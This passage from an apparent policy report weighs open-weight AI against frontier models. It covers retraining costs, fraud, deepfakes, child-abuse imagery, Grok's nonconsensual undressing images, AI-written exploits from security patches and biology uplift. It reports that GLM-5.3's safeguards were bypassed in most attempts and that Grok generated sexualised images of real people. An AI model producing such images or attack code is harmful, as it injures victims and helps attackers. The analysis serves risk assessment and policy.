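The largest open-weight models need several data-centre chips, so most people would have to rent a server to run one. Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card take longer to match the frontier, but Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they did so within a year.

A later score fits that estimate. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score about ten months earlier. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the Alibaba model would take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. Compression can make a model somewhat worse, and this is only one model, but a delay of about ten months seems plausible.

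Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper every year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of running models with similar scores on a benchmark fell between April 2024 and October 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for them. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, an $85 attack run would cost between $8.50 and $17 a year later.

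Earlier researchers reported prices falling by a factor of up to 1,000 a year, but they compared the price per token. Newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens to reach an answer. The rate also depends on the standard of performance. On a test of difficult science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the worst. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, from open-weight models and after allowing for cheaper hardware, that better algorithms account for a factor of about three a year. They had much less data on software engineering, where their results are consistent with no fall in cost.

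### How long it would take to retrain a model

If nobody published any weights, an outsider who wanted a frontier capability would have to wait until better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to train it to an amount they could afford. If the compute needed falls by a factor of k each year, a fall by a factor of F takes ln(F)/ln(k) years.

If the compute needed for a training run fell a thousandfold, a run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would need only 10^23. At full speed, the sixteen chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites would take nearly 200 years to finish the larger run and about ten weeks to finish the smaller one. The table shows how long a fall of that size would take at different rates. The last column assumes that chip performance per dollar also keeps doubling every two years.

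| Yearly fall in compute needed (k) | Years for a thousandfold fall in compute | Years for a thousandfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

A regulator would plan very differently for six years than for less than two, but researchers don't agree on k. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for pretraining had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. A rough analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 compared the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. The yearly factor came out at 16 or about 60, depending on how the results were averaged, and factors for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000. The analyst's best guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true value lay between 2 and 200.

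The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower figure covers only pretraining, while the higher ones include post-training improvements and apply to developers who are catching up and can distill stronger models. The total leaves out the compute used for those stronger models and the extra compute that newer models use on each question, which makes the fall look steeper. Tuning to benchmarks also makes it look steeper.

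The choice of starting point can matter even more. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 nearly six months earlier, with about 11 times as much compute. xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 a month before GPT-5, with about 86 times as much. Converted to yearly rates, these differences would put k at about 170 with GPT-5 as the starting point and over 3,000 with Grok 4. Neither is believable as a general rate. When a developer uses a great deal of compute to reach a capability early, later models look extremely efficient by comparison. Epoch AI also labels its compute estimates for both older models speculative.

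Publishing a model's weights makes retraining unnecessary, so the lag ends when someone publishes or when retraining becomes cheap, whichever happens first. At present publication happens first, within months, while cheap retraining takes years. But this depends on a fairly small number of companies choosing to publish. If they all stopped, an outsider who couldn't steal or buy access to a model would face the much longer wait for cheap retraining shown in the table.

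### What a lag of months means for the three positions

Supporters of controls on training have less time than the retraining figures suggest. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. If an open-weight model followed four to ten months later, anyone could download a comparable research assistant between December 2026 and June 2027. This is only a projection, because nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag in AI research. If it is right, the problem Barnett fears, of downloaded models doing AI research, would arrive sooner.

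The retraining figures are more encouraging if a ban takes effect before anyone has trained the dangerous model. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would come within that limit after about four years if k were 3, but after little more than one year if k were 60. The highest estimates of k partly reflect developers learning from stronger models, which wouldn't exist under a ban. The lower estimates are therefore a better guide here, especially if governments also managed to restrict research.

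Based on the measurements, Toner's adaptation buffer seems to last about half a year for hacking. Defenders can't count on the full half year, since Z.ai moved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only two months without a new base model. Withholding weights is the most direct way to lengthen the buffer. Z.ai's delay gave defenders two more weeks before anyone could download that model, regardless of how many chips the downloaders owned.

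Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that public models trail the frontier by a few months at most. That is about right for the general indices but too low for hacking or for private tests. The difference hardly affects their objection to controls meant to keep a known capability from the public permanently, because a lag of ten months would be as inadequate as one of three. It matters more for a temporary restriction. If a hospital needs eight months to replace a vulnerable system, a ten-month lag would give it enough time, while a three-month lag would leave it exposed for five months.

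## Harms that released models can cause without any further advance

Criminals can clone a voice or make a fake nude from someone's photograph with open-weight models that people downloaded years ago, so the lag between open-weight models and the frontier no longer protects anyone from these harms. Chip controls don't help either, because the hardware for running these models isn't scarce.

### How little hardware a campaign needs

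In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND estimates how much computing power a criminal would need to run a campaign with small open models. The paper covers models with fewer than 30 billion weights, which people can increasingly run on cheap hardware.

He first measured how quickly small models were improving. Hugging Face kept a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 open language models, and Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of abilities such as mathematics and following instructions. For five average scores between 30% and 50%, he collected the models that had beaten that score by a given date and noted the size a quarter of the way up from the smallest. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. (He consulted his web sources in May 2025, so the year probably ended around then.)

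Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned small models to these tests. His measure would also fall if hobbyists uploaded many small models, even if the smallest model that could reach the score stayed the same size. The trend is probably real, but "tenfold" is a rough figure.

He then worked out the computing power for four campaigns, each modelled on a real case:

- In 2015, criminals impersonated staff at the network equipment company Ubiquiti and stole over $46 million. In Puri's version, a model writes 2,500 to 25,000 emails over 15 to 30 days.
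- Around the Brexit referendum, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets. Puri has a model write 50,000 to 100,000 posts, again over 15 to 30 days.
- In voice-cloning fraud, callers imitate someone the victim knows. Puri's software transcribes what the victim says, composes an answer and speaks it in a cloned voice, all within two seconds.
- DeepNude, an app released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Puri has an image model make 75,000 to 150,000 such pictures over 50 to 100 days.

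To estimate the computation these require, Puri ran small text, speech and image models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and measured how much computation each output took. Dividing the total by the time available gives the speed a criminal's hardware must have. He repeated the calculation many times with different message lengths, image sizes and model sizes, and raised his upper estimates tenfold to allow for steps he had left out, such as researching a victim.

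The requirements are so small because generating text takes little computation. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it writes. The largest phishing campaign, with 25,000 emails of 500 tokens from a model with 30 billion weights, would therefore take about 7.5 × 10^17 operations. The criminals have at least two weeks to generate the emails, and a chip performing 10^15 operations a second could in theory finish in 13 minutes.

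For each of the four campaigns, one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could supply much of the estimated range of computing power. Ten V100s, available on eBay for a few thousand dollars, would exceed the highest estimates. US export controls covered neither chip when Puri wrote.

Puri argues that if a government lowered its thresholds enough to cover such campaigns, it would hurt honest users first. He estimated the compute for five ordinary jobs, including protein research and spam filtering, and concluded that each needs more than any of the campaigns does. His figures don't fully support that, because he estimates that transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre takes at most 10^14 operations, while the smallest version of the disinformation campaign would take about 10^16.

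But his policy conclusion holds as long as harmful and useful jobs overlap in how much computation they require. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 operations, and training a system that recommends advertisements takes up to ten times as many. Any limit strict enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop both of these jobs.

A more important limit is that Puri measured the cost of producing the material, not whether anyone would fall for it. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns, but he cites experiments that make it likely. Models with 7 billion weights were as politically persuasive as many larger ones, and people could identify faces and voices faked by small models only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

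His phishing estimate also assumes the criminals have already taken over the email accounts they need. A disinformation campaign needs thousands of social media accounts, and a fraudster needs somewhere to receive the money. These are probably harder to get than ten old chips, and platforms and banks can restrict them.

### Fraud and cloned voices

People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this, or 4.3%. The share varied by type of crime:

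| Type of crime | Total reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false-relationship scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fake job offers and applicants | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
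| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

The FBI's $893 million total covers losses from complaints that contain references to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Nobody knows how much of that loss AI caused. The total may include people who lost money on a fake AI investment, and a scammer who used a fake video of a celebrity might have got the same money without it. The FBI also thinks many victims don't realise that a scammer used AI, which would make the total too low. It has no comparable count for earlier years, so the figure can't show a trend.

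These figures also weaken some of the evidence for an AI crime wave. Puri cites the $2.9 billion that businesses lost to email compromise in 2023 as a sign of generative AI's effects. Two years later, those losses were only about 5% higher, and complaints mentioning AI accounted for 1% of them. He also cites a survey by the security company McAfee in which a quarter of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. The FBI puts reported losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. Many victims never report fraud, but the gap is still large, and the survey counted second-hand experience.

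Investigators rarely disclose which models scammers used. The FBI describes scams that use cloned voices, fake videos of famous people and scripts written by chatbots. Existing tools can produce all of these. A newer model would probably add little to fraudulent emails, since older ones already write well enough, but it might add a lot to investment fraud. The gangs behind much of this fraud, mostly in Southeast Asia, force trafficked people to win victims' trust in long conversations. AI already helps the gangs run thousands of conversations quickly, and a model that could manage the whole deception would let them approach many more people.

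### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse that IWF analysts assessed in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. In October 2026 the IWF warned that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 still images for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for all of 2025.

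AI imagery is still a small part of all reported child abuse imagery. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Of the reports it received that year, 491 contained realistic AI material, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That is about one in 640, although one report can lead to many images.

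The true number is higher, perhaps much higher. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, and the best fakes now look like photographs. The IWF also can't see what offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks. But some of the growth may reflect where its analysts chose to look.

Offenders mostly use open models on their own computers. The IWF has seen them warn one another that hosted services could identify them, and some forums ban members who use such services. Offenders adapt the open models with small add-on files, which an ordinary home computer can produce. In December 2025 analysts found 202 adapted models on a single forum, some of them made to depict real victims. Survivors therefore find new images of themselves circulating decades after the abuse.

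Newer models clearly make this harm worse. AI-generated still images were already convincing in 2024, when the IWF judged 90% of those on one forum realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs. The first fully synthetic videos that year were jerky and easy to spot. A year later, convincing video was common, and some newer models could imitate a particular child from one picture, with no add-on file. Scenes with several people still contain visible errors, so the videos could become more realistic.

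### Undressing real people

The DeepNude app used a variant of pix2pix, an image model small enough to run on ordinary hardware. People downloaded it over 95,000 times in its first week. The original code was soon taken down, but others had already posted copies, and versions are still in use.

In late December 2025 the same abuse spread to a hosted model. Users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit.

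CCDH also published a broader estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok made in that time. The sample must have contained about 100 images of children, so sampling error alone could make the 23,000 figure a fifth too high or too low. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The estimate therefore doesn't show how many of the images undressed people against their will, although a great many surely did.

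Grok needed no new capability to make sexualized images of real people without their consent, since DeepNude had done much the same six years earlier. xAI made the abuse easy and public. A user could request an image by replying to a stranger's photograph on X, and everyone following the conversation would see the result.

Other figures suggest that the problem is widespread among children, but they don't isolate AI's share. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. A study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the child protection network ECPAT, which the IWF cites, estimated that at least 1.2 million children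 had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That is over a hundred times the number of AI images and videos the IWF assessed in 2025, which suggests that much of this material never reaches a hotline.

### When the harm comes from relying on a system

Fraudsters and abusers benefit at least somewhat from better models. In other cases, the system may be very simple, and people suffer because an institution trusts it.

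The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is one of the best documented cases of harm from an automated system. The welfare agency checked the earnings that benefit claimants had declared each fortnight against their annual income in tax records. If the agency had no fortnightly pay records, its software divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

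Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, which the software averaged to A$1,000 a fortnight. She had truthfully declared no earnings while on benefits, but she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. The agency told her she owed money unless she could prove otherwise, which might mean finding payslips from years before.

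When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated in this way might not be lawful.

Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26, which takes no training run or advanced chip. The government chose to assume, wrongly, that people earned the same amount every fortnight, removed most of the human checking and left claimants to prove the assumption wrong. A frontier model applying the same rule would have produced the same debts. Robodebt wasn't AI in the usual sense, but it is useful here because the harm did not depend on the software's capabilities.

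In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit alleging that its recruitment software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he didn't commit, after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to poor security footage. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they often spent about 20 seconds checking a bombing target proposed by a system called Lavender. The army replied that its analysts must examine each target independently.

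More accurate software would have helped in the Detroit case, so a freeze on AI progress could prolong some of these harms. But better models may also lead institutions to check results less and automate more decisions.

### Which downstream measures reach these harms

Takedown duties apply to an image regardless of how it was made. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. British children can send images of themselves to Report Remove, and the IWF then works to have the images taken down. Removal spares victims some further exposure, but it comes after the first viewers have seen the image and doesn't delete private copies. Platforms are also slow to remove images when nobody forces them to. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its Grok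 sample remained on X after the company had begun to restrict Grok.

Restrictions on a tool work best when someone hosts it. X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added further blocks within a week. The company could have done this on the first day. Even after these changes, the separate Grok app reportedly still let users digitally undress people. Nobody could restrict DeepNude in the same way once copies had spread.

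A country can still punish people for having such a tool. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) describes a British ban on models made or adapted to produce child abuse imagery, with up to five years in prison for developing one. The ban gives police a reason to act on files they find on a suspect's computer, which no hosting company could delete. The bill was still before Parliament in March, so the rise in images in the first half of 2026 is little evidence of whether the ban works.

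A lack of laws against AI-generated abuse imagery can hinder police. In a 2025 operation against a group that shared such imagery, police from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. Europol, which supported the operation, said the lack of national laws on this imagery had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. Since 2024, South Korea has punished people for possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes as well as for making them. More than 80% of those arrested in the country's deepfake crisis were teenagers, so schools may have as large a role there as the courts.

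Payment checks matter more against fraud than anything done to the model. At least $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, which victims can rarely get back. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its programme against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That reduction is worthwhile but small, since reported losses from these scams reached $7.2 billion in 2025 alone and were still growing. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, which gives the banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. Companies can protect themselves against voice clones of any quality by calling back on a number they already hold before they send money.

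Filters inside the model are less promising because, as Puri observes, a fraudulent telephone script can look much like honest marketing. The same is true of the phishing email in Narayanan and Kapoor's example.

Audits and courts have a mixed record on automated decisions. New York City has required employers since July 2023 to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether their software is covered, so audits can't do much, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law.

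A Federal Court case ended Robodebt only in 2019, although an appeals tribunal had ruled against debts of this kind in 2017. The government had neither challenged those rulings nor stopped the scheme. Robert Williams's lawsuit led to a more useful result, a 2024 settlement under which Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition match alone. The rule will also apply to any face recognition software the department buys later.

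### Could controls on training have prevented this?

Supporters of upstream controls can reasonably reply that stricter rules might have stopped developers from training or releasing these models. Even now, controls might limit the harm or keep the fakes cruder.

Some models that can cause harm took relatively little computing power to train. Stability AI reported using about 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips to train the first version of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image model. Even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, that comes to 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold. It is also below the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, although they would require approval and monitoring for such a run. DeepNude's model was much smaller, and some of the speech models that fool listeners have fewer than 10 million weights. To prevent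 these smaller models, a government would have had to license AI research in ordinary university departments, years before anyone knew what the research would lead to.

A better argument for limiting compute is that it would reduce harms that grow with the number of machines, such as mass surveillance, as Puri grants. Grok, running on a large company's servers, made about 190 sexualised images a minute. The fastest version of the deepfake campaign Puri describes, which uses a few old chips, makes about two. But one image sent to the victim's school or employer may do most of the damage to her, and limits on chips won't prevent someone from making it.

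The argument about quality is strongest for video. If governments had delayed the open video models of 2025, the IWF would probably have found far fewer than 3,443 abuse videos that year. Delaying the next generation could postpone the more complex scenes that today's models get wrong, as well as software that runs an investment scam from start to finish. It would not affect existing stills and cloned voices, or an agency that estimates fortnightly income by dividing a year's income by 26.

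## Hacking and biological misuse, where both old and new models matter

Voice-cloning scams need no further progress in AI, but hacking and biological misuse are mixed cases. Models that anyone can download already help with both, but newer models have helped hackers much more than older ones did, and the same may happen in biology. A halt to larger training runs would therefore prevent only part of each harm.

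### Turning security fixes into attacks

When a software company repairs a flaw, the repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can still attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Security researchers call the delay before a fix reaches users the "patch gap". Working backwards from a fix to an attack used to take scarce experts weeks or months. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft issued its fix. In a 2020 study, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

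The open-weight model GLM-5.3 can now write working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested it on the six versions of the browser that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The model could use only what was public on the day of each release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It produced a working attack on all six versions. The attacks would have exposed the files on the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page, even if they clicked on nothing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12.

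The $1,000 price doesn't include preparation. Epoch AI, where the researchers work, spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox experiments, including early tests and a realistic test environment. It spent about the same on Google's Chrome browser, which GLM-5.3 never broke into. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that Mozilla hadn't known about. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder. But none of the companies hosting GLM-5.3, including its developer Z.ai, refused any of the requests, although the researchers had described the work only as a security exercise.

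Xiao and colleagues had done a similar study at Anthropic in June, using the company's closed models with their safeguards switched off. They chose 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs web code and 21 fixes to the core of Windows, and gave each model three attempts per fix. A model first had to trigger the flaw that the fix addressed and then turn it into an exploit that gave an attacker real control.

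| | Firefox (18 fixes) | Windows (21 fixes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that Claude Mythos Preview triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Flaws that Claude Opus 4.8 triggered | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Half of these Firefox fixes had taken 19 days or more to reach users. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them.

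These results don't show that GLM-5.3, which succeeded six times out of six, is better than Mythos Preview, which succeeded eight times out of 18, because the tests differed. Anthropic scored every fix separately and tested one component of the browser. Epoch AI tested attacks on the whole browser, which is harder, but the model needed only one way into each version and had far more time. Together, the two studies show that by October anyone could download a model with roughly the ability that Anthropic was still withholding from the public in June. Neither study covers a complete criminal campaign, in which an attacker must also find victims, deliver the attack and avoid being noticed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

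### What defenders did with the head start

Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether restricting a model gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These were a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

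Defenders had nine weeks before the public could use a comparable model from Anthropic. For hacking, the head start lasted longer because Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for attacks. It ended when someone published a similar model without effective safeguards. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, about 20 weeks after the Mythos announcement. That period is an example of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

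Large companies with their own security staff used Mythos Preview well. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. By 22 May, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By July, they had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

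All these totals come from Anthropic, and most count discoveries. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Public records are a useful check. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Companies usually disclose a flaw when they have a fix for it, so this is fairly good evidence that repairs sped up too.

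Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, did worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched, and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its data.

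The numbers looked even worse in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all as low severity. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, regards the project as a failure.

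That verdict is too harsh. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The ledger probably undercounts open-source repairs as well, since VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442, and treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had found and fixed the flaws in time.

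The ledger lists over 1,600 findings as duplicates. VulnCheck attributes them to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the flaw independently. If so, an unrepaired flaw doesn't stay secret for long, and the next person to find it may be an attacker. The shortage in 2026 was therefore of people to check and repair flaws, and a longer restriction on Mythos Preview wouldn't by itself have supplied them.

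### How close open-weight models had come by autumn

In AISI's tests, open-weight models had been four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and GLM-5.3 was roughly that far behind. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). It did less well on long attacks, completing three of the security company Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model but still behind the leading closed ones.

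The biggest difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is who can use them for an attack. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with this result.

A company that hosts its model can also give some customers more access than others. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals whose identity and work it has checked. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. Ordinary users got no help with any of them. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks for customers approved only for defensive work. They blocked none for customers approved to carry out authorised test attacks, and the model completed 34 tasks for them, as many as it did with no safeguards.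 Z.ai can vary access in this way only for people who use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own servers.

Z.ai argues that defenders need open models most. Baptista and Chen report its view that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, rather than depend on a few companies with closed models. Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The Glasswing record partly supports both views. Volunteers could use better tools, but most of their backlog is flaws that AI has already found.

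By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, whom Donweb cites, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributions is mild evidence, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a month is less time than WannaCry's creators needed.

### The PHP emergency

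Two weeks later defenders had to work much faster. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

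By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation. PHP's developers and the best-staffed websites evidently responded within days. Those websites could also shut visitors out in an emergency, a disruptive step that a hospital or a water company may not be able to take. A small business whose website nobody maintains may take months to install the fix, and the lack of reported mass exploitation in the first five days is weak evidence of what will happen to it over those months.

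The emergency also shows the limits of the head start. Six months after Project Glasswing began, one of the most widely used pieces of software on the internet still contained two critical flaws. Defenders found them first this time, using models that companies host. If a criminal with an open-weight model had found them first, there would have been no fix to install and nobody would have known to limit access.

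Software makers can shorten the patch gap whatever happens to AI. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues want developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them. Xiao and colleagues also propose reducing the number of flaws by rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. These measures do little for medical devices and industrial control systems, which operators can often update only during planned maintenance.

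### How a released model becomes more dangerous

GLM-5.3 is a good reason to doubt that a government can settle how dangerous an open-weight model is by testing it before release. It differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training, which more than doubled the model's scores on exploitation tests, according to Z.ai's model card. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

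The model card says the model's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected as the company did more post-training. But Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company can't have been very surprised that the ability improved.

Someone who measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability perfectly in June could still have badly underestimated what the same base model would do by August. Nobody could have withdrawn the June weights once this became clear, and others who had downloaded them could in principle have trained them further. They would have needed chips, suitable practice tasks and skilled staff, and Z.ai hasn't said how much computing power its own post-training took. Chip controls may therefore still slow large-scale post-training, even though a limit on the size of new pretraining runs would not.

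Better surrounding software makes a model more capable without changing its weights, for example by letting it run programs, search the web, check its own answers or divide a long task into steps. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that most of the improvements they studied, including this kind of software and light fine-tuning, were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than 20-fold. Improvements that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

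In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, once the researchers had paid for their set-up, each further attack cost about a hundredth of what they had spent in total. Such software is as easy to copy as model weights, so if one group published a good set-up, every owner of the model could benefit.

Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally after release. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users damaged a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often didn't reveal the change.

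### How much general models help a novice in the laboratory

AI could contribute to a biological attack in two ways, and controls on training affect them differently. A general model such as a chatbot can advise someone who lacks expertise, while a specialised model trained on DNA or protein data can help an expert design something new.

On written tasks, advice from general models makes a large difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biosecurity questions. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

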